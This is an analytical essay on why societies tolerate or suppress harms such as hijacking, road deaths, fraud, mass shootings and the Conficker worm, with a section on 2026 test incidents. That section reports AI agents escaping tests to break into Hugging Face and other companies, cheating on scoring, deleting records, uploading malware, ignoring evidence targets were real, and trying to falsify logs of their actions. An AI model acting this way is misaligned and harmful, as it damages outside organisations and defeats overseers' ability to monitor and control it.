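At first the group had to deal with 250 addresses a day. The operators then released a version that could choose from 50,000 a day, most of them controlled by national registries. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 countries to cooperate, some of which had laws that made blocking an address difficult. Most countries, including China, agreed to help. Many of the group's members had full-time jobs and did this work unpaid at night and on weekends. They missed two addresses in March, and nearly a million computers received the new version that month.

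About a week after April 1, the operators used those computers to install a program that warned of invented infections and offered to remove them for $50 to $100. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten report in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus program. Most of them probably got it some other way, because only about a million computers had the version of Conficker that could install it, and it cannot be that nearly all of their owners paid. Police in several countries arrested people linked to the fraud in 2011, and one later received a four-year prison sentence. But Microsoft had apparently not paid its reward by late 2015, according to Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*.

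The operators released no more versions after April 2009. Nearly all the working group members whom the Rendon Group interviewed considered the effort to cut the operators off from their botnet a success, and it did deny them the use of most of it. Whether the working group prevented a disaster is less clear. The operators do not seem to have tried very hard to get the infected computers back, and they are only known to have used them for ordinary fraud. They may have planned something worse and given up because of the publicity, but there is little evidence of this.

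Governments played a small part. Law enforcement agencies followed the group's discussions, but the US government contributed little to its work. In May 2009 President Obama cited the "disorganized response to Conficker" as a reason to reform federal cyber security.

### Six years without an operator

Public interest faded quickly after April 1. *Why the Conficker Worm Is Still Plaguing Windows Users* (Prince, 2009) reported that the worm was still trying to infect 50,000 more computers a day in May, according to the security company Symantec. The working group regarded its inability to clean infected computers as its biggest failure. The computers' owners had little reason to act, since Conficker used so little computing power that they might never notice it.

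The group pointed the blocked addresses at its own servers, a technique called sinkholing. These servers could not clean an infected computer, but they recorded its attempts to get instructions. Asghari and colleagues used the records from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare infections in 62 countries. They took the average number of IP addresses seen per hour, to avoid counting a computer again each time its address changed. They then divided this average by each country's number of broadband subscribers, so that large countries would not look worse just for having more computers.

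Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, more than a year and a half after the operators' last update. By then the worm had probably reached most of the computers it could infect. After the peak, the number of infections followed a simple curve quite closely:

N(t) = H·e^(−γt)

Here H is the number at the peak, t the number of weeks since then, and γ the weekly rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009, so the yearly fall was

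1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) = 37 percent

At that rate, infections take about a year and a half to halve and almost ten years to fall to 1 percent of their peak. Infections fell by about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 percent in the fastest.

Several governments and internet industries had set up national centres to speed up the cleanup of infected computers. Germany's centre identified infected computers, warned their owners through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a telephone helpline. Asghari and colleagues expected countries with such centres to clean up faster, but found no sign that they did. Their test gave a p-value of 0.54, so a difference at least as large would arise by chance more than half the time if the centres had no effect.

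That is good evidence against a large effect, but only a handful of countries had centres, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's work on Conficker had happened before the centre opened. Finland is a more hopeful example. It had been notifying owners of infected computers since 2005 and had unusually few infections for years. But some other rich countries without national centres also had low peaks, so Finland's programme may not fully explain its low infection rate.

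Differences in wealth and software piracy explained much more. After allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, Asghari and colleagues found that a country with a high piracy rate had about 5.5 times as many infections at its peak as one with a low rate and similar technological development. Piracy and technological development together accounted for 78 percent of the variation between countries. These are correlations, but a plausible mechanism is that people who turn off updates to protect an unlicensed copy also miss security fixes.

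Internet providers could identify infected customers, but helping them cost money and most of the benefit went to other people. Some providers may have decided that a botnet without operators was not worth the trouble. Two North American providers that warned their customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated messages and others were soon reinfected.

Ignoring Conficker was riskier than it looked, because computers that still had the harmless worm were often open to worse infections. In late 2014, about 15 percent of the addresses infected with Gameover Zeus, a botnet that criminals had used to rob bank accounts, also appeared in the Conficker records. A stricter day-by-day comparison reduced the overlap to 6 percent, still far more than one would expect by chance.

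### How many infections remain

SecurityWeek reported in 2011 that about two million computers were still infected. Asghari and colleagues put the number at nearly a million in 2014, and DomainTools, an internet security company, reported more than 700,000 infected addresses in 2015. The latest widely reported estimate, from 2019, is about 500,000.

If the million infections of 2014 had kept falling by 37 percent a year, only about 100,000 would have been left in 2019. The estimates come from different methods, which may explain part of the gap. But detections by the security company Trend Micro also suggest that the decline slowed. Trend Micro reported 2.56 million detections in 2012, and Dark Reading's *Conficker* reports about 290,000 in 2015, 300,000 in 2016 and 330,000 in 2017. The worm was most persistent in manufacturing, healthcare and government organisations, probably because they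 keep old computers to run equipment that is expensive to replace.

Other botnets have stayed active after their operators no longer controlled them. Mozi infected home routers and cameras, and a significant share of those machines were still active nearly two years after somebody shut the botnet down in 2023.

Somebody has to keep a botnet like this cut off from its operators for as long as it exists. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, now does much of this work by running sinkholes and sending network owners free daily warnings about infected machines. Shadowserver (2025) reports that the foundation needs at least $5 million a year and that fewer than 1 percent of the organisations that receive its reports help pay for them, which is the kind of free riding Olson would have expected.

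### Deleting malware from other people's computers

Police have sometimes removed malware directly. In 2011 the FBI took over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a program that stole passwords, and a court allowed the FBI to delete it from computers whose owners had consented in writing. The network of infected computers shrank by 90 percent in the United States and 75 percent worldwide. In August 2023 the FBI deleted Qakbot, which criminals had used to install ransomware, under a court order that did not require each owner's consent. A database kept by Qakbot's operators listed more than 700,000 infections over four years, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*.

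A version of the spying program PlugX is a closer comparison to Conficker. The US government attributes it to hackers working for China. It spread by itself on USB sticks, and its operators seem to have abandoned it. Sekoia, a French security company, took over the internet address that sent the program instructions and found that the program would accept a command to delete itself. French authorities offered this method to other countries. By January 2025 the FBI had used it, with court warrants, to remove PlugX from about 4,200 American computers and networks.

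In the Qakbot and PlugX operations, the authorities could send the malware a command it would accept, and they had a court's permission to do so. The Conficker Working Group had neither advantage. It controlled the addresses that infected computers contacted, but the worm's creators had designed it to accept only their instructions. The group was also an informal alliance of companies and volunteers, with no legal power to change software on strangers' computers.

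Even with that power, officials have reason to be careful. A faulty command could disable thousands of computers at once, some of them in hospitals, and many owners would object to the police altering their machines without their permission. The courts' involvement answers part of this objection, but a judge in one country cannot authorise changes to computers in every country.

Removal also may not last. In 2019 French police took over the server behind Retadup, another worm that spread on USB sticks, and made infected computers delete the worm. The operation cleaned 850,000 computers, according to Antipov's *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (2026). Securelist's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) reported that the worm was spreading again in November 2026 and installing other malware.

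### What Conficker could not do

People made all of Conficker's improvements. They released five versions in less than five months, some of them designed to defeat the working group's latest measures. Once they stopped, the worm could not find a new flaw to exploit when owners repaired the old one. It also could not earn money or rent computers, unlike a program that could adapt and support itself financially.

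Conficker depended on a shrinking number of old computers, because Windows 7, released in October 2009, did not have the flaw that the worm had first exploited. Infections fell as people replaced infected computers with new ones, but this happened slowly. Asghari and colleagues found that in many countries infections fell more slowly than the market share of the vulnerable versions of Windows, which suggests that infected computers were among the last that people replaced.

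Conficker is also a poor guide to how governments would treat a worm that was still doing serious damage. They left the clean-up to others after the working group had already made the botnet nearly useless to its operators. If the worm had kept disrupting hospitals and navies, governments would probably have had to do more.

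## AI agents that attacked outside systems in 2026

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task with little direction from a person, for example by running software or visiting websites. Some agents can find new flaws to exploit, which the Conficker worm could not do. In 2026, agents from at least four companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Nobody is known to have been hurt. These agents had owners and ran on computers that their developers or testing partners controlled, so somebody could switch them off. Self-sustaining agents would be much harder to switch off.

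### The incidents

On July 8, OpenAI began testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

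The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the attack to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

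METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Its team spent six days at the company and used AI tools, which it says were often unreliable, to read most of the records. METR let OpenAI redact the report but says no unexplained redaction affected its conclusions. It also admits that, while editing, it considered whether the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

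In another case, OpenAI agents turned a German website into a message board.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into outside organisations. It disclosed the six runs on July 30 as three incidents, and a later search found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the model connected to the internet.

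In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. A third model stopped when it identified its target as real.

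Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing, according to CNN. *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

### How the companies responded

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" to the world, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI*. It said it was isolating its tests more strictly, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. According to *奥尔特曼谈OpenAI模型入侵Hugging Face* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, chief executive Sam Altman admitted the company had made mistakes and said losing control of an AI system was no longer purely theoretical.

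In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Holding back a finished product costs a company more than issuing a statement. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long for a new model.

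In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its real targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models themselves had behaved badly by dismissing evidence that their targets were real and taking harmful actions to finish a task. Anthropic also added monitoring, set new rules for its testing partners and called for a coordinated way to pace the development of the most advanced AI.

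Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026).

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, many of the largest technology companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Nvidia then led dozens of companies in forming an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. The models that attacked Hugging Face were not open-weight, but open-weight models are perhaps three to six months behind the leading ones, and users can sometimes remove their safeguards.

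### The lawsuits

In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI said the case had no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a larger case on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and misled the public about its precautions. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

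Bonta blames the company for the attack, which he argues was foreseeable and resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He rejects what the complaint calls "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok". Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that he refused at a press conference to "pass off the blame to machines".

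Earlier reporting supports part of this account. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* investigation that found two employees had told top executives the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI company had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support that response, but they do not excuse OpenAI if it ignored its employees' warnings.

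Bonta sued under two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. California also has a law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, but it did not cover the attack, according to KQED. Under that law, developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

The penalty for an unfair business practice is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be small for a company of OpenAI's size:

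80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could impose a far larger penalty by counting each person the company misled. More importantly, Bonta is asking for an order that would make OpenAI change how it tests its models. He argues that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments. If he wins, a judge could require precautions that OpenAI now takes voluntarily.

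### Washington, the states and Britain

The American government took its most forceful known action against an AI company before the Hugging Face attack. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice.

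The federal response to the attack itself has been much weaker. The FBI declined to comment in the first days (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Congress has not passed a law in response.

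State officials moved faster. By August 4, a group of 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird had told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on August 24, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta served one on September 30. Bird and Alabama's Steve Marshall are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so the pressure on OpenAI came from both parties.

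Some of OpenAI's legal trouble is unrelated to the hacking. At least eight states had already sued it over harm they say its chatbot does to users, and Florida announced its suit in June, before the attack.

On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, and the disclosure of risks and incidents, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British law on AI, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Governments that agree to the compact would still have to decide how to enforce it.

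### Press and public

The Hugging Face attack drew wide coverage in July, and news organisations returned to it when OpenAI and METR published their reports in late August. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) presented the findings as a list, and Fortune (2026) examined what OpenAI had left out. Some commentators on AI safety complained that much of the August coverage was brief and treated the findings as routine news. The *New York Times* published its investigation in September, and California's suit led to more stories in November.

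Many Americans already distrusted AI before the 2026 incidents. In a Pew survey from June 2025, half of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Polls that show similar attitudes now are therefore weak evidence that the incidents changed people's minds.

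AI was newly prominent in the midterm elections of November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale wrote that candidates had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These issues affect voters more directly than an attack on a company that many of them had probably never heard of.

An analysis in *Transformer*, a publication about AI policy, found that AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, while those funded by the industry did poorly. The Democrats won both houses of Congress, and *Transformer* judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

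### Engineering failure or last warning

People disagree about what these attacks mean, even when they agree on what happened. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story". After Anthropic's disclosure, he repeated the argument in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, writing that security practices that have worked for three decades still decide the outcome. On this view, companies told their models to hack, removed the usual safeguards and failed to secure the test environment.

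Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The models kept working on the exercises they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign that they had other goals or tried to hide what they did. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of trials, compared with roughly 30 percent for two later models.

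Others see the attack as a warning of something much worse. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Burnham has warned that AI may soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. If they are right, the Hugging Face attack could be one of the last warnings people get while they can still recover from their mistakes.

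The details of the agents' behaviour support this more worrying interpretation. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 percent of the records METR checked. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Agents better at hiding their actions might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

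Anthropic's experiments also suggest that the faulty setup was only part of the problem. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points, giving the model clearer evidence that its targets were real. The model generally continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the same model also took unauthorised actions on the internet in a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so better isolation would not have prevented that incident without a change to the test plan.

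The two readings are compatible, since poor security let the agents reach the internet and the models' behaviour explains what they did there. Better security is the quickest remedy, but it depends on companies applying it every time, and OpenAI's 80 losses of control give little reason to expect them to. The claim that this was a last warning is harder to assess because it is a forecast about future models, and the damage so far has been modest.

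### What is actually in force

Most laws and government programmes that now apply to advanced AI are older than the public debate about the attack, which began on July 21.

| Measure | Adopted or announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California law requiring safety plans and incident reports | September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York law requiring incident reports within 72 hours | December 2025 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
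| Federal framework for early access to models | June 2026 | Voluntary |
| Illinois law requiring independent audits | July 2026 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | November 2026 | Undecided |
| Britain's proposed international compact | November 2026 | Under discussion in 2027 |

The Illinois law was probably too far along by July for the attack to have inspired it. Another proposal, from METR, would have companies log such incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the most serious ones, The Decoder reported.

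The Hugging Face attack led to inquiries, which are one sign of suppression. But the later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google did not lead any government to halt this kind of testing. California was able to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because it issues their permits, but no state agency had issued OpenAI a permit for its tests.

Spending is harder to judge. OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which could cost it a great deal in a competitive market, but outsiders cannot easily check how much of any delay those requirements cause. Less than five months have passed since the attack, so it is too early to know whether the effort will last. The main new measures already in operation are the companies' own precautions, which they remain free to relax.

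## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Hijacking has two rows in the table because American policy changed at the start of 1973. Road deaths, fraud and shootings also have more than one row because their outcomes differed. The "host activity" column lists the people who would have to put up with a remedy, or how they responded to it.

| Case | Diffuse losses | Visible deaths | Private mitigation | Culpable actor | Choke point | Host activity | Worst case | Outcome |
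|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking, 1961–1972 | No | Few | Compliance, some insurance | Known, often in Cuba | Boarding gate, barely used | Airlines resisted screening | A detour, later a crash | Tolerated |
| Hijacking since 1973 | No | Few, except in 2001 | Little | Known, usually caught | Boarding gate, used | Airlines gave way | A deliberate crash | Suppressed |
| Road deaths, United States | No | Many | Insurance, safer cars | Drivers, often not blamed | None in use | Most adults drive | One crash | Tolerated |
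| Drunk driving, United States | No | Many | Designated drivers | Drivers, blamed and reachable | None in use | Few defend it | One crash | Tolerated at a lower level |
| Road deaths, Sweden | No | Some | Safer cars | Road designers share responsibility | None, but many safer roads | Drivers accepted barriers | One crash | Much reduced, with a goal of zero |
| Driverless cars, California | No | Few | Companies' own precautions | Company, reachable | State permit, used | Few users so far | One fault in every car | Restricted after single incidents |
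| Spam | Yes | None | Filters | Mostly out of reach | A few banks, used by brand owners | Email users, barely affected | A nuisance | Tolerated |
| Card fraud | Yes | None | Refunds | Rarely caught | Payment checks, kept loose | Shops want easy sales | A limited loss | Tolerated |
| Investment scams | No | Few, mostly hidden | Few refunds | Mostly abroad | Banks and platforms, partly used | Users of fast payments | A victim's life savings | Tolerated, with growing effort |
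| Ransomware | No | Mostly in statistics | Backups, insurance | Mostly abroad | Ransom payments, mostly legal | Victims want their systems back | Weeks without fuel or power | Tolerated, with growing effort |
| Mass shootings, United States | No | Many | Guards, drills | Known, soon dead or caught | Gun sales, partly used | A third of adults own guns | Dozens dead | Tolerated through deadlock |
| Mass shootings, Britain and Australia | No | Many, in a few attacks | Little | Known, soon dead or caught | Gun licences, used | Owners resisted and lost | Dozens dead | Suppressed |
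| Conficker | Yes | None known | Updates, antivirus software | Creators not caught | Web addresses, used | Owners barely affected | Disruption of the internet | Operators cut off, infections tolerated |
| AI agents' attacks, 2026 | No | None | Companies' own precautions | Developers, reachable | Developers' test systems | Companies racing to release models | Loss of control | Too early to tell |

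Only hijacking since 1973 and mass shootings in Britain and Australia clearly count as sustained suppression. California's treatment of driverless cars comes close, but it is too recent to show whether the effort will last.

### Hijacking before and after Flight 49

American hijacking before and after November 1972 offers the sharpest comparison because so much stayed the same. Airlines already had metal detectors and used them on passengers who matched the profile. The penalty did not change either. Hijacking had been a capital crime since 1961, with a minimum sentence of 20 years, as Landes notes. The hijackers' mental health does not seem to have changed much. Of the 60 caught before 1973, 15 went to mental institutions, as did two of the 12 caught from 1973 to 1976.

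Hijackers' demands had changed, however. Southern Airways paid the men who seized Flight 49 about $2 million, enough to cover roughly 67 detours to Havana at $30,000 each. The men also threatened to crash the plane.

Compliance therefore became expensive for the airlines at about the same time as the worst case became more frightening, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Fear of a crash was probably not enough by itself to bring about universal screening. The military had prepared for a crash during Barkley's hijacking in 1970, but the government did not order universal screening for another two and a half years.

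Screening began six weeks before the agreement with Cuba, so the agreement did not prompt the government to act. The death toll had not risen sharply either. Hijackers had killed a handful of people by the end of 1972, and one or two more deaths would have seemed few to anyone who compared them with road deaths.

The airlines were also wrong about how their customers would react. *The Security Fixation*, an October 1974 article, reported no significant protests when detectors appeared in airports and said that most Americans considered them a minor burden. It put their cost at more than $300 million a year, about four times Landes's figure for 1974. Even at that higher figure, the cost would have been only about $1.50 per passenger, based on the passenger numbers implied by Landes's calculations.

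### Whether people have to die

A society can suppress a harm that kills very few people. In *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2003) counted 90 deaths in fatal hijackings of American airliners from 1970 to 2000. They missed at least three killings in the early 1970s, including Howard Franks's, but the total was still lower than the number of Americans who die on the roads on a typical day.

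The ransomware cases are a closer pair, because the criminals and their methods were much the same. The Colonial Pipeline shutdown drew a stronger response than the deadlier attacks on hospitals. In 2025 a London hospital confirmed that a patient's death was linked to an attack, but even that led to no emergency measures.

The number of people who die at once seems to matter more than whether anyone can trace each death. Most victims of ordinary gun homicides are also known by name and mourned by their families, but Luca and colleagues found that mass shootings prompt far more gun bills per death.

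A related idea in psychology is the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to do more for a particular person in danger than for an unknown one. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) examined four possible causes. The most important was that rescuing an identified victim usually saves a large share of the people at risk. If one child is trapped in a well, a rescue saves everybody in danger, whereas a safer road saves a few people out of millions.

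The effect itself looks weak. A meta-analysis of 41 studies by Lee and Feeley, *The identifiable victim effect* (2016), found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in helping that it accounts for:

0.05² = 0.0025, or a quarter of one percent

The identifiable victim effect was reliable mainly under particular conditions, such as when the victim was a single child in poverty, shown in a photograph. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic and found no effect. Their estimate was .000 on a scale where 1 would mean that identification explained everything, and the upper bound of the 95 percent confidence interval was .003.

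There is more support for "compassion fade", a tendency to help less as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?* found it in a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people. But legislators respond far more per death to a massacre than to a single murder, which is the opposite of compassion fade. Experiments on charity may be a poor guide to how governments respond to violence.

### Blame and the reach of the law

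People find it easier to act against a harm when they can blame someone for it. Drunk drivers and sober ones use the same roads and similar cars, but in the United States only deaths in drunk-driving crashes have fallen since 1982. Police could find drunk drivers, courts could punish them, and hardly anyone defended them.

In 2013 the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested whether intent alone makes a harm seem worse. Their 80 participants read about a chief executive whose poor investment had reduced his employees' pay. Some read that he had done this on purpose, and others that it was a mistake. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports that those who thought it was deliberate rated the harm 39 percent higher.

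Ames and Fiske then checked people's estimates against a correct answer. They told 55 people that a man had caused a water shortage by diverting a river, either accidentally or deliberately, and briefly showed them an itemised list of the damage, which totalled $2,862. People told it was an accident estimated $2,753 on average, and those told it was deliberate estimated $5,120, which is 79 percent too high.

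The bias remained when participants had a separate space for punitive damages and when the researchers paid them for accuracy, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*. The participants were therefore not simply adding a punishment to their estimates of the damage. Ames and Fiske think people exaggerate the damage because they want to blame the culprit. In a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, they introduced a way to measure that desire directly.

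Even people with legal training rate intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones with the same outcome. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020) asked 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal lawyers and 64 other people to rate harms on a scale from 1 to 9. Each story had an intentional and an accidental version, both ending in the same injury or death. All three groups rated the intentional harms as more severe, and intent accounted for about half of the variation that remained after the analysis separated out other influences. Baez and colleagues describe the legal experts as less biased in some respects because they judged accidents more leniently. But the experts rated intentional harms about as severely as everyone else did, so the gap between their ratings of intentional and accidental harms was wider.

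These experiments are good evidence that intent makes a harm seem worse, but they do not show that it makes people value a life more. In a 2009 study, the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between preventing deaths from different causes, using traffic deaths as the benchmark. Respondents valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as highly as one from a natural disaster, but no more highly than one from a traffic accident (Vanderbilt Law School, *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*).

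That result counts against the view that intent explains why the United States suppresses terrorism and tolerates road deaths, but not decisively. People face a much higher personal risk on the road, which may have raised the value they put on traffic safety. In *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, by contrast, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) thought that dread and lack of control might double the usual value of preventing a death, which then averaged about $6.5 million.

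Even a doubling of the value people put on a death is far smaller than the factor of a thousand or more that Mueller and Stewart's figures imply for American counterterrorism spending. Something else must explain most of that gap.

Mass shootings in the United States show that having an identifiable culprit is not enough for a society to suppress a harm, since police usually identify the killer within hours and the shootings continue. Suppression also does not always require reaching the culprit. Screening stops hijackers before they board, and the British and Australian gun laws restricted weapons after the gunmen were already dead or in prison. Sweden cut its road deaths by about three fifths while shifting some of the responsibility from drivers to road designers. But when nothing else can stop a harm, as with much fraud from abroad, it matters a great deal that the authorities cannot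 reach the culprits.

### Filters, refunds and armed guards

It is hard to tell whether private protection reduces the demand for government action or just fills the gap when governments do too little. Spam fits the first fairly well, because Congress acted while spam still bothered people and has done little since filters improved.

Fraud allows a comparison within one country. Britain's new reimbursement rule covers bank transfers, where refunds had been less common than for card fraud. One would expect this if refunds weaken the demand for action. In the United States, however, card refunds rest partly on a legal limit on cardholders' losses, so politics created some of the protection that keeps card fraud off the political agenda.

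American schools are a better example of protection that follows political failure. They hire guards and hold drills because they expect more shootings, and the guards are unlikely to have caused the deadlock in the Senate. Parents whose children practise hiding from a gunman are also unlikely to think the problem has been solved.

Private protection can stop working, as it did with hijacking. Complying with hijackers and carrying a little insurance kept losses small until hijackers began to demand large ransoms and kill people. Private mitigation seems to reduce political demand for suppression when it leaves victims with little to complain about, as spam filters and card refunds do, but much less when people are killed.

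### Controls that nobody uses

Governments do not always use a choke point, even when it is easy to control. The boarding gate was available for years before the government required airlines to search everyone there. The banks that served spammers were also a choke point, but spam had no opponents as powerful as the sports leagues that persuaded Congress to block gambling payments.

Software companies used the banks against pirates for their own reasons. Suppression is therefore possible even when losses are spread widely, as long as at least one organisation loses enough to act. British payment firms also did more against fraud once they had to bear half the cost of refunds.

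However, organised victims with concentrated losses look for the remedy that is cheapest for them, which may not end the harm. This can produce the opposite of what Olson's theory might lead people to expect. The airlines were few, well organised and directly harmed by hijacking, but they used their influence to oppose screening because complying with hijackers' demands cost them less.

Even determined efforts to suppress a harm tend to fall short when there is no choke point. Drunk driving persists after four decades of campaigning, partly because drunk drivers start from millions of homes and bars, too many for police to check.

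Conficker was partly suppressed and partly tolerated because only some of its harm had a choke point. The group cut off the worm's operators by blocking web addresses. Infected computers could still pass the worm on without those addresses, so everyone else learned to live with its spread.

Some harms can be suppressed without a choke point. Countries have eliminated measles by vaccinating people one at a time. But that took a cheap vaccine and millions of people willing to accept it, and no such protection exists against hijackers or fraudsters.

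### The people who must put up with the remedy

Britain's Parliament banned handguns after the Dunblane killings, but the government left the law on shotguns and rifles, which were more widely owned, largely unchanged after the Cumbria killings. The comparison is useful because the country and its political system were the same in both cases. The Dunblane killings were probably more shocking, since most of the victims were small children, so ownership may not explain the whole difference in response.

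Whether a society adopts a remedy ultimately depends on whether the people who dislike it can block it, not only on how many people it affects. Australia had many more gun owners per capita than Britain, and some of them protested angrily, but both main parties supported the new law. American gun owners had a major party and the Senate's rules on their side.

In the spring of 2002, Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed Harvard law students to test how far inconvenience changes opinion about airport screening. Security staff could either search only passengers who fitted a profile, which included race and national origin, or screen everyone and make every passenger wait longer. Among students told that they would not fit the profile, 44.7 percent preferred profiling when the alternative was a ten-minute wait for everyone, and 73.9 percent preferred it when the wait was an hour.

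Longer waits made much less difference to students told that they would be singled out, whose support for profiling rose only from 50 to 56.3 percent. Students' estimates of how many people terrorists would kill had no measurable effect on whether they supported profiling.

The survey was small, with fewer than 50 students in each group, and law students may care unusually strongly about civil liberties. Still, it suggests that people's views on a security measure can depend more on who has to wait, and for how long, than on how dangerous they think terrorism is. Screening in 1973 took little time and treated all passengers the same, which may help explain why so few people protested.

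### Fear of the next incident

The response to the Colonial shutdown supports the idea that fear of the worst case can drive policy even when no one has died. An attack on a single hospital, however harmful, did not suggest a disaster on the scale of a long fuel shortage.

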